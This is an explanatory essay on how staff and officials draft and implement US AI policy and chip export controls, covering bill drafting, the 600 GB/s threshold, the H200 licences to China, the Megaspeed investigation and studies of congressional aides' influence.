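Senior officials can usually edit a draft, so the drafter has the most influence over provisions those officials don't notice or have no time to rewrite. A first draft can also be rejected, as the mandatory version of Trump's June 2026 testing order was.

### Bills

An aide usually starts with a page or two describing what the member wants. Lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel (each chamber has one) turn this into legal text. They are nonpartisan, work confidentially for members of both parties, and do not advise on whether a policy is wise. But the aide has to answer their questions, such as whether a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run or when it finishes, and who is responsible if two companies train a model together. An aide who tells them to do whatever the last bill did is still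 making a policy decision, perhaps without realising it.

The committee's lawyers then rework the bill, often replacing the whole text with a version that the chairman supports. They also ask for technical advice from the agency that would carry out the law. Agencies usually give this advice in private and add that it does not represent the administration's position. The advice can still change policy. For example, if BIS says it would need two years to write a rule, the committee may drop a six-month deadline.

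The final negotiation can leave most members with little control over the wording. For the annual defence bill, the leaders of the two armed services committees and their staff settle the differences between the House and Senate versions. They ask other committees to approve provisions in their areas, so the three chip bills needed Senator Tim Scott's approval. The other members then usually get a few days to vote on thousands of pages they cannot amend. Their choice is close to the accept-or-reject case in the model.

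*Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), a survey of 137 congressional counsel by the law professors Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, provides the best evidence on how congressional drafters work. Nearly all the counsel said that the need for compromise makes statutes ambiguous. About nine in ten also cited lack of time, and about as many cited a wish to leave the decision to an agency. Many said that drafters repeat themselves on purpose to make sure a law covers everything, whereas judges generally assume that every word adds meaning.

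The survey relied on lawyers' descriptions of their own work and was not about AI, but it suggests that a vague term in an AI bill is often deliberate. Since *Loper Bright*, it has become riskier to leave a term vague so that an agency can define it. Drafters who want the Commerce Department to decide what "loss of control" means should now say so in the bill.

### Executive orders and the AI Action Plan

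Policy staff in the White House write most executive orders. Under a procedure that President John F. Kennedy set in 1962, the Office of Management and Budget collects comments from the agencies, and the Justice Department then checks the order's form and legality. A President in a hurry can shorten the process because he can waive his own procedures. The lawyers shape much of the wording, including phrases such as "to the extent permitted by law", which let an official sign an ambitious instruction without claiming a power that no statute grants.

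Comments can change the substance too. A draft of Trump's order against state AI laws leaked in November 2025. The version he signed in December added that his proposal to Congress should not override state laws on child safety and some other subjects. Several Republicans had criticised the draft, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they, agency officials or White House staff secured the exception.

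Dean Ball, a policy writer, describes himself as the primary staff drafter of the AI Action Plan of July 2025. He joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy that April and left in August. Trump had ordered his advisers in January to produce a plan within 180 days, and the White House received more than 10,000 public comments on it. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the finished plan, which recommends more than 90 federal actions.

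Ball was therefore in government for about four months, and his name is not on the plan. His account supports the claim that someone below the top of the White House can write a major policy, but it doesn't show how many of the plan's policies he chose. Trump's January order had already set the main aim of American dominance in AI, and Sacks and Kratsios had strong views too. The early drafts are not public, so outsiders can't see what Ball's superiors changed.

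A drafter can leave a lot open through the choice of verb. For example, the plan recommends that officials "explore" using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, which an agency could satisfy with a few meetings. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills that Scott approved in December 2026, would make a similar idea a legal requirement.

### Regulations

Specialists and lawyers at the agency normally draft a regulation and a preamble that explains the reasons for it. For export controls, they usually consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs then reviews significant rules and sends them to other agencies for comment. If staff cannot settle a disagreement, it goes up to deputies and eventually to cabinet secretaries.

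The public can normally comment on a draft rule before it takes effect, but BIS issued the remote access rule as an interim final rule, so it already binds companies. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that comments are open until 18 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. BIS will then have only 30 days to change the rule before existing data centres need licences.

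*Inside Agency Statutory Interpretation* (2015), by the law professor Christopher Walker, reports a survey of 128 officials who draft rules. About two in five agreed that their agency interprets a statute more aggressively when it expects judges to defer to its reading. *Loper Bright* should therefore have made some drafters more cautious, though perhaps less at BIS, because its export decisions are hard to challenge in court.

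Walker also found that the people who write regulations help write statutes. Nearly four in five of them said their agency always or often gives technical help with bills on the laws it administers, and about three in five said it gives substantive help that often. An official at BIS may therefore suggest wording for a bill, draft the rule under it and later advise companies on what the rule means. Such officials know the subject well, but they may also want to give their agency more power.

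### A limit of 600 gigabytes per second

The chip rule of October 2022 shows how much can depend on a single parameter. The rule required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip passed two tests:

- it scored at least 4,800 on the measure of computing power now called TPP
- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips

Nvidia's A100, then its standard AI chip, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore met both thresholds, the first narrowly and the second exactly.

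A month later Nvidia announced the A800, a version for China that had the same computing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so the A800 did not need one.

The slower connection was a modest handicap. Suppose a training run on A100s spends 80% of its time calculating and 20% moving data between chips. On A800s, the second part takes 1.5 times as long:

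0.8 + (0.2 × 1.5) = 1.1

The run would take 10% longer, and the buyer could roughly make up for this with 10% more chips. Even if moving data took half the time, the run would take only 25% longer. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese technology companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for about $1 billion that year, and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. Nvidia used the same method to turn the far more powerful H100 into the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained V3.

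BIS dropped the bandwidth test in October 2023, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. For less powerful chips, BIS added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Connection, GB per second | Licence for China under 2022 tests | Licence for China under 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
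| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The drafters of the second rule expected companies to redesign their chips again. According to a summary on Mondaq, chips that were below the density threshold but went against the rule's original intention could fall into a "gray zone" and require advance notice to BIS. Nvidia still kept the H20 under the limits. Its score was just under a new limit of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was under the limit of 3.2 for chips with lower scores. BIS had also set no limit on how fast a chip could read its memory. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, which helps when a model is answering users' questions.

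The drafters used the bandwidth test to separate chips that companies connect by the thousand in data centres from powerful chips for home computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300 but has no fast connection to other chips, so the 2022 rule did not cover it, though the 2023 rule later did. A limit of, say, 300 gigabytes per second would have covered the A800 and still kept the gaming exception.

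Nobody seems to have said publicly who chose 600. The number dates back to at least August 2022, when the government told Nvidia that it needed licences for the A100, the H100 and future chips that matched the A100 in both performance and connection speed. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) reports that several national security agencies had studied the question extensively before the October rule. The drafters may have overlooked how easily Nvidia could slow the connection, or someone more senior may have accepted that risk to preserve some sales. The A800 is therefore good evidence that thresholds matter, but not that a junior official set this one.

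### Who wrote the remote access rule?

When BIS announced the remote access rule on 15 November 2026, it said the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies often act on White House instructions but normally present the result as their own. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

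Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule. He thought it might point to a breakdown in how the departments coordinate export controls, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. The rule had appeared in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, and BIS would have to enforce it despite having just attributed the text to someone else.

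The statement followed a public quarrel over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Two days before the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He also said his own deputy had been pushing for the listing (Financial Express, *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*).

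Under the regulations, Commerce shares the decision with other departments. It chairs a committee that can add a company to the list by majority vote, and it publishes the entry. State, Defense and Energy are regular members, and Treasury joins where appropriate. It is unclear whether the committee ever voted on Megaspeed.

IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, relaying a report by Axios, describes repeated warnings to Kessler at meetings of deputies. He reportedly answered, "That's a decision for the secretary." People familiar with the discussions said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted a listing because it could worsen relations with China. The same report described a conversation between Lutnick and Bessent about Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department denied. But Trump acknowledged tension between the two departments and suggested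 that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

BIS probably wrote more of the rule than its announcement implies. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a planned rule that Commerce might show to trade groups in September. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said the department was finishing the text. The 132-page rule also amends many technical provisions that few people outside BIS know well. Most likely, BIS had a draft, and Treasury and National Security Council staff rewrote it or insisted on provisions that Commerce did not want. None of the departments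 has published the drafts that would settle this.

In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, a National Security Council official under Biden, attributes the rule to the controversy over Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive the week before amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The controversy may well explain the timing, but Commerce had been considering a rule since at least August.

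BIS's statement does not weaken the rule legally, because the official with the power to issue the rule issued it. The statement mainly shows that BIS's specialists can control a rule's text for months and lose that control within days if their secretary is in political trouble. Staff elsewhere in the government may then gain the influence they lose. Lutnick has reportedly agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, and senators could ask him who chose the limit of 12 million TPP.

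### Drafts from companies and advocacy groups

Companies and advocacy groups also write legal text and offer it to officials. The best-documented federal example comes from finance. In 2013 the New York Times compared a House bill on derivatives with Citigroup's proposals. More than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected the bank's recommendations, and two important paragraphs matched its wording almost exactly.

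Groups worried about AI risk also do this. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in Biden's AI order and that the order's reporting requirements closely resembled RAND's proposals. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also supported Horizon's fellows in Congress. RAND's researchers knew the subject well, and the administration was free to reject their ideas, but few readers of the order could have known where those requirements came from.

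The arguments for letting outsiders draft text are mostly practical. An aide who covers AI, energy and trade cannot write a good definition of "training compute" in an afternoon, but an engineer at an AI developer can point out that a proposed definition would count the same operations twice. Specific wording is also easier to criticise than a request for "sensible rules", because an opponent can check each word.

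But a company's technical knowledge also lets it write an exception that only it understands. Nvidia's engineers could have told BIS in 2022 that they could cut a chip's connection speed without losing much performance, but the company had strong reason not to. Large companies can also afford more lawyers than safety groups or start-ups, so officials who rely on submitted text will mostly see the large companies' preferences.

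Officials often need outsiders' help with drafting, so a ban on outside drafts would probably make laws worse. A better rule would require offices to publish any legal text they receive from outsiders, and to show it to the people most likely to object before using it. A start-up or a rival chipmaker might then spot an exception that suits the drafter in time to have it removed. Publication would do less to limit informal pressure. In March 2026 the Commerce Department announced a tiered licensing structure for AI chip exports, then withdrew it little more than a week later after the industry objected, Tom's Hardware reports.

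## What officials decide when they carry out a policy

Even carefully drafted laws, orders and rules leave choices to the officials who carry them out. This room for choice is called discretion, and some of it comes from vague terms. If a rule restricts "significant" computing power without giving a number, the official who answers a company's question decides what "significant" means for that company.

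Case-by-case review gives officials more freedom, because they can defend either approving or denying a licence. They may approve many sales even to buyers the government distrusts. During the Biden administration, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that BIS had approved licences for more than $23 billion in sales to blacklisted Chinese companies and denied only 8% of applications. Companies tend not to apply when they expect a refusal, so the low denial rate makes BIS look more lenient than it was. But the committee's chairman pointed out that the head of BIS could have tightened the policy himself.

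Officials also have discretion that no law mentions. BIS can't investigate every suspicious shipment, so supervisors decide which ones to pursue. If a supervisor assigns agents to AI chips in Malaysia instead of aircraft parts in Turkey, violations involving the aircraft parts will probably go unpunished.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described how police officers, teachers and welfare workers cope with too many cases and too little time. They develop routines, such as sorting people into types and dealing with easy cases first. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy, since they determine what the public gets. Export officials also have heavy caseloads, but they fit this account only partly, because their superiors can read the files they work from and several departments review the important cases.

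Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast gave a more reassuring account in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). They argued that politicians don't have to watch officials constantly, because they can choose procedures that expose unwelcome decisions early. If an agency has to announce its plans, take comments and justify itself with evidence, the groups that stand to lose will complain to Congress before the decision is final.

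Export licensing has few such procedures. Congress exempted it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The 2018 export control act also keeps licence applications confidential unless Congress or the Commerce Secretary decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Rival companies and security experts can't object to a licence they don't know about. Two cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much officials could decide under these conditions.

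### The H200 sales to China

President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, reports that the decision followed intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that the company agreed to give the government 25% of its H200 sales there.

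The administration then had to find a lawful way to collect the money. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a closed-door interview to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 2 December 2026. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said afterwards that Teter had warned Nvidia it could not legally just hand over profits, and that the administration had devised a 25% tariff instead, according to The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government taxes the chips when they enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China.

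Trump's decision left open which Chinese companies could buy the chips, how many they could have and what safeguards would apply. In January 2026 BIS published a rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Licensing officers now had to weigh each application on its merits and no longer had to justify an approval as an exception.

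Officials then drafted the conditions for licences. They wanted sellers to identify cloud companies' customers before shipping, and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia called the first requirement a deal-killer and wanted to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands. *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Freedom Bunker's summary of reporting by Semafor and other outlets, says Teter told more than a dozen officials on a call that January that he had discussed the issue with Trump and Huang, and that Trump "wants this to go fast".

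The vetting threshold matters a lot. A company with 20,000 H200s would be vetted if the threshold were 3,000 chips, but not if it were 30,000, and it could reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold in about five months with its chips running at 40% of full speed. Teter's remark also put the officials in an awkward position. Trump had approved the sales, but the officials had only a company lawyer's word for how much caution Trump was willing to give up for speed.

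Chinese buyers commented on the conditions too. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, sent Teter the proposed conditions in early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, combined their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several US agencies.

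The committee's Republican majority published this under a heading that says Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. That claim goes further than the testimony. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), a Reuters report, says it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the edits. The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants. Consulting Nvidia is easy to defend, because a condition that no seller can meet amounts to a ban. Letting the buyers comment on safeguards meant to restrain them is harder to defend, at least with no one on the call to argue the other side.

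By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about 26% of the 3.4 million that sellers had applied for. If all these chips were as fast as the H200, they would equal roughly a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approvals of 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The identical figures suggest that officials were capping the number of chips for each buyer.

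Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. But RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June. Tencent, with 17% of the approved chips, had been on the list since January 2025, so BIS knew the Pentagon's view of it. Being on the list does not by itself bar exports to a company.

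According to the records, every Nvidia and AMD application also described the risk of diversion as "low". Applicants have an obvious reason to write that, and an official needs time and good intelligence to challenge it.

*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information in November, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff in the preceding months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc. Given the timing, this pressure may have affected later licences more than those approved by May. A department that objects can normally appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the President, but the report does not say whether any did.

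Very few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. None had shipped by May, and Kessler told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but were very small. The Chinese government was holding back import approvals, and chips piled up in Hong Kong. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed chips of this generation to China.

Even the few sales raise doubts about the safeguards. Khaleej Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October although it was on a US blacklist. According to Meeks, Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia on where the chips went after delivery.

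| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To allow the sales in exchange for 25% | Trump, after negotiating with Huang |
| To collect the money as a tariff | Administration officials, in Meeks's account |
| To review each application instead of presuming refusal | The Commerce Department |
| What conditions to put on licences | Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, after comments from Nvidia and Chinese buyers |
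| Which buyers to approve, and for how many chips | BIS, after consulting the other departments |
| Whether approved chips arrived | Nvidia and the Chinese government |

Trump made the largest choice, since no official below him could have opened the Chinese market to the H200. But the same policy could have led to 100,000 approved chips or three million. Kessler, who was involved in most of the later decisions, is a political appointee confirmed by the Senate. Outsiders can't tell how much the career staff below him changed those decisions, because the released records include BIS's decisions but not its licensing officers' recommendations.

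The records also test the theory that procedures keep Congress in control. Committee chairman Brian Mast used his power under the 2018 act to publish them on 19 November, six months after the last approval they cover. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters had reported in July that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications. Legislators could therefore complain in private before the records were published, but the public pressure that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast rely on came only afterward.

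### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, denies allegations that it diverted Nvidia chips to China, and no court has found that it broke the law. In this case it is especially important to distinguish allegations from a witness's testimony and from findings that an official body makes under a legal standard.

US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 into possible export violations, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that Qazinform summarises in *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month.

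Teter gave a different date, testifying that he told the company to block sales in October 2025. Malaysian trade records obtained by Bloomberg show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest processors, worth about $787 million, that November. Both dates could be right if Nvidia stopped its own sales while other manufacturers kept selling servers with Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. Teter said Nvidia might not have told those manufacturers about the block.

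He also testified about his contact with the investigators. In 2025, after learning that Nvidia executives had met a lawyer for Megaspeed and Alice Huang, a former executive there, he understood that they wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Kessler, who referred him to the enforcement officials handling the case. When he asked them, they reportedly said that sharing information about an open investigation would be "highly unusual".

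Some contact was unavoidable, because investigators needed Nvidia's sales records. Nvidia says it approached the department to provide information and help stop illegal shipments, and Commerce says Kessler never ordered anyone to share information with the company. Even so, questions from Nvidia's top lawyer, asked with Kessler's permission, could make an agent wonder how aggressively to investigate. Bloomberg later reported that the Megaspeed sales figure Nvidia gave the government was about 50,000 chips too low.

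The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, write that this happened after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce agents. The Wall Street Journal reported that some Justice officials feared Kessler's contact with Nvidia had "tainted the investigation". The order of events does not prove that the contact caused the transfer, since BIS can impose civil penalties but cannot prosecute, and a serious criminal case would have gone to Justice anyway. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness by December 2026.

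Commerce could restrict Megaspeed without waiting for a conviction. It can put a company on the Entity List if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. Officials can have good reason to delay, since listing a suspect alerts it that they are watching, but the reported reason for this delay was diplomatic.

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick delayed it each time. The article relies on six unnamed sources who heard the discussions or were briefed on them. According to them, Lutnick warned of a trade war with China at the November meeting in the Oval Office, but Trump sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the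 other officials. Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back", although his colleagues thought the President had just decided. The Commerce Department did not immediately comment.

If this account is accurate, a cabinet secretary used delay to keep a policy that the President had rejected. But one of the sources also said that Lutnick had earlier changed Trump's mind in a private meeting. If so, Trump himself made at least one of the reversals, and Lutnick was persuading him rather than disobeying him. All six sources may also have sided with Bessent, since the article quotes nobody who defends the delay.

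Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November, 18 days after Trump's reported third approval. It also listed six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said it would presume that licence applications for any of them should be refused. A listing means that officials have found a company to be a risk, but it doesn't prove that the company committed a crime. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that one of the related companies is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and promised to challenge it. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. The department had also held off listing other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

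Officials still had to choose the terms of the listing. They left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. Commerce had given it to other companies it suspected of seeking AI chips. McGuire argued that without Footnote 4 the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters mainly for weaker ones. McGuire thought the omission could be a mistake or a deliberate choice.

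### How a shortage of staff makes policy

BIS is small relative to the industry it regulates. Congress gave it about $235 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, 23% more than the year before. Megaspeed's recorded imports of Nvidia processors in November 2025 alone were worth more than three times that $235 million.

The bureau has especially few staff abroad. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security wrote in 2025 that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Even a dedicated officer could visit the region's data centres only occasionally, and the remote access rule of November 2026 has given BIS much more to check there.

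Licensing also slowed. In 2023 BIS took 38 days on average to answer an application. By August 2025 officials were calling the backlog the worst in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*, which relays a Reuters report. Experienced staff had left under pressure to retire, and important posts were empty. Staff complained that Kessler had told them to limit their contact with companies and to record every meeting in a central spreadsheet. Teter was calling Kessler at about the same time, so the largest chip company still had access that smaller exporters were losing.

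A small shortfall in staff can create a long queue. Suppose an office receives 160 applications a day and can decide 150. After a working year of 250 days, it has 2,500 undecided applications, and a new applicant waits about 17 working days longer than one who applied at the start of the year. If both rates stay the same, the wait grows by the same amount every year.

An understaffed BIS is too strict with companies that apply for licences and too lenient with smugglers. Companies cannot ship while they wait for a licence, so a backlog works like a temporary refusal that no official had to justify. A shortage of investigators also leaves chips unchecked, and those chips can go wherever the buyer wants.

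Senior officials can shape policy by choosing which licence applications staff handle first. If Kessler tells staff to start with applications for H200 chips, a company that wants to export machine tools waits longer, even though no rule gives AI chips priority. More staff would reduce this power, but BIS has to compete with companies such as Nvidia for engineers who can judge whether a data centre's stated purpose is plausible.

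### Instructions that agencies did not carry out

Agencies sometimes fail to carry out instructions at all. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University checked whether agencies had met the requirements in two executive orders and a statute on AI. Using public information, they could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements. For example, 88% of the agencies they examined had not published a required plan for how they would use their power to regulate AI.

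The researchers may have missed work that agencies did without publishing it. Later evidence suggests that agencies comply better when the White House monitors them. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 requirements on management and hiring from Biden's AI order and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. This result isn't directly comparable with the researchers' findings, because the auditors had access to internal documents and examined a small set of tasks with early deadlines.

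Secrecy makes such counts harder. While the framework for testing models under Executive Order 14409 was unpublished, outsiders could not check whether it contained what the order required.

### Job protection and candid advice

Most career officials can be candid with their superiors partly because they are hard to dismiss. An agency normally has to give them notice, reasons and a chance to reply, and they can appeal to an independent board. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, issued a regulation that removes these protections from career posts that influence policy, once the President orders them moved into a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. The office estimated that about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce, would be moved.

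The criteria for such posts include drafting regulations and having substantial discretion over how an agency uses its legal powers. They could therefore cover many of the people who write chip rules or set licensing policy at BIS. They are a weaker fit for agents who investigate smuggling.

Supporters argue that voters elect the President, not his civil servants, so he should be able to remove officials who obstruct his policies. This concern is reasonable because a specialist who dislikes an order can delay it for months by asking for more analysis. The regulation forbids agencies from dismissing people in these posts for their political affiliation, although the agencies themselves would have to enforce that ban. In the Megaspeed case, however, the officials accused of delaying the President's decision were Lutnick and Kessler, whom he could already dismiss at any time.

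Making officials easier to dismiss would probably make their advice less honest. An officer who thinks an H200 buyer will pass chips to the Chinese military gains little by saying so if her superior wants a quick approval and can easily dismiss her. In the model of delegation, easier dismissal brings an aide's goals closer to the principal's, so the principal can more safely defer to her. But her advice becomes less informative if she starts reporting what he hopes to hear.

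Expertise could also suffer over time. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007) that officials who care about policy invest in specialised knowledge when they have secure jobs and some discretion to use it. A BIS official has much less reason to spend years learning to trace shipments through shell companies if she may lose her job after the next election.

An official who stays may object by phone instead of in a memo. Her superior would still hear the warning, but an inspector general or a congressional committee that later asked why BIS approved a sale would find no record of it.

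## How much staff change outcomes, and whether they should

Staff can take part in a decision without changing it. Suppose ten officials review a memo on a chip licence, all ten recommend approval, and the Secretary approves. If any one of them had been ill that week, the Secretary would still have received the same advice. Evidence that staff draft bills, write options and process licences therefore shows that federal AI policy depends on having staff, but not that it matters much which people have the jobs.

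A staff member's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the likely replacement had held the job. The comparison is with a replacement because offices rarely leave important posts empty for long. If an aide persuades a senator to shorten a reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and the runner-up for the job would have done the same, the aide's counterfactual effect is zero. If the runner-up would have needed two more months to persuade the senator, the aide's effect is that the change came two months sooner. The effect can be harmful if the runner-up would have given better advice.

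### A rough estimate for one aide

The chance that an aide changes the outcome on a particular issue is roughly the product of three other chances:

chance of changing the outcome = chance that the issue falls to the aide × chance that the senator follows the advice × chance that a replacement would have advised otherwise

These numbers are invented for illustration. If the three chances are 30%, 50% and 20%, their product is 3%, or about one issue in 33. The table shows how much the product changes with different guesses.

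| Situation | Issue falls to the aide | Senator follows the advice | Replacement would differ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 30% | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| The aide is the office's AI specialist | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| The senator has strong views of her own | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.6% |
| The replacement has the same training and outlook | 30% | 50% | 5% | 0.75% |
| The replacement has nearly opposite views | 30% | 50% | 60% | 9% |
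| All three guesses low | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All three guesses high | 60% | 80% | 60% | 29% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of almost 600, so anyone who gives a confident figure for an aide's influence is mostly reporting their own guesses. The third guess is the hardest to check because nobody sees the advice the runner-up for the job would have given.

The guesses also affect each other. A senator has more reason to question unusual advice, which is the kind a replacement would not have given. If she follows it only a quarter of the time, the starting figure falls from 3% to 1.5%. Even that is a little too high, since she might have rejected the replacement's advice and made the same decision anyway.

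But an aide deals with many issues. Someone who handles 20 of them over two years, with an independent 3% chance of changing the outcome of each, has about a 46% chance of changing at least one (1 − 0.97^20). Most of these changes would be small.

### Studies of aides who change offices

One way to study whether staff change outcomes is to compare offices that have employed the same aide. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) used employment records to link House members who had shared a senior aide, such as a chief of staff, within the current Congress or the previous two. It covered seven Congresses between 1997 and 2010, with about 440 members in each, and tested whether linked members had more similar legislative effectiveness scores, which depend on how many bills a member sponsors, how important the bills are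 and how far they get.

Linked members' scores were slightly more similar than seniority, party and committee posts would predict. If the members linked to a Representative scored one point higher on average, the Representative's own score was 0.043 points higher (95% range about 0.01 to 0.10). This is a small effect, since the average score is about one point. Sharing senior aides made no measurable difference to how members voted. When the links also included policy aides, voting records were slightly more similar, by 0.028 points for each point of difference in the linked members' ideology.

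Similar members may hire the same aides. To check this, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at pairs of members who had not yet shared a senior aide but later would. The estimate for these pairs was 0.027, with a range from −0.033 to 0.071. That range includes zero and the main result of 0.043, so the test can't rule out that similar members hire the same aides.

*Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, a working paper by Kao and Ji (2025), found a much larger effect. Kao and Ji followed roughly 15,000 House aides from 2016 to 2022, about 2,800 of whom changed offices. If an office starts producing more bills when an aide arrives, and the aide's old office produces fewer, they attribute the change to the aide. They estimate that aides account for at least 40% of the difference in the number of bills between more and less productive offices. The share was only 20 to 25% for bills that got out of committee or passed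 the House, stages at which committee staff and party leaders have more influence.

The 40% is the combined effect of everyone in the office. The average office in the data had about 13 aides, so an equal split is about 3% each, though legislative aides presumably account for more than the people who answer the phones. The figure also includes the effect of anything that follows an aide from job to job, such as a lobbyist who supplies draft bills. The number of bills is also a poor measure of influence on policy, since an aide can write twice as many bills without any of them getting out of committee.

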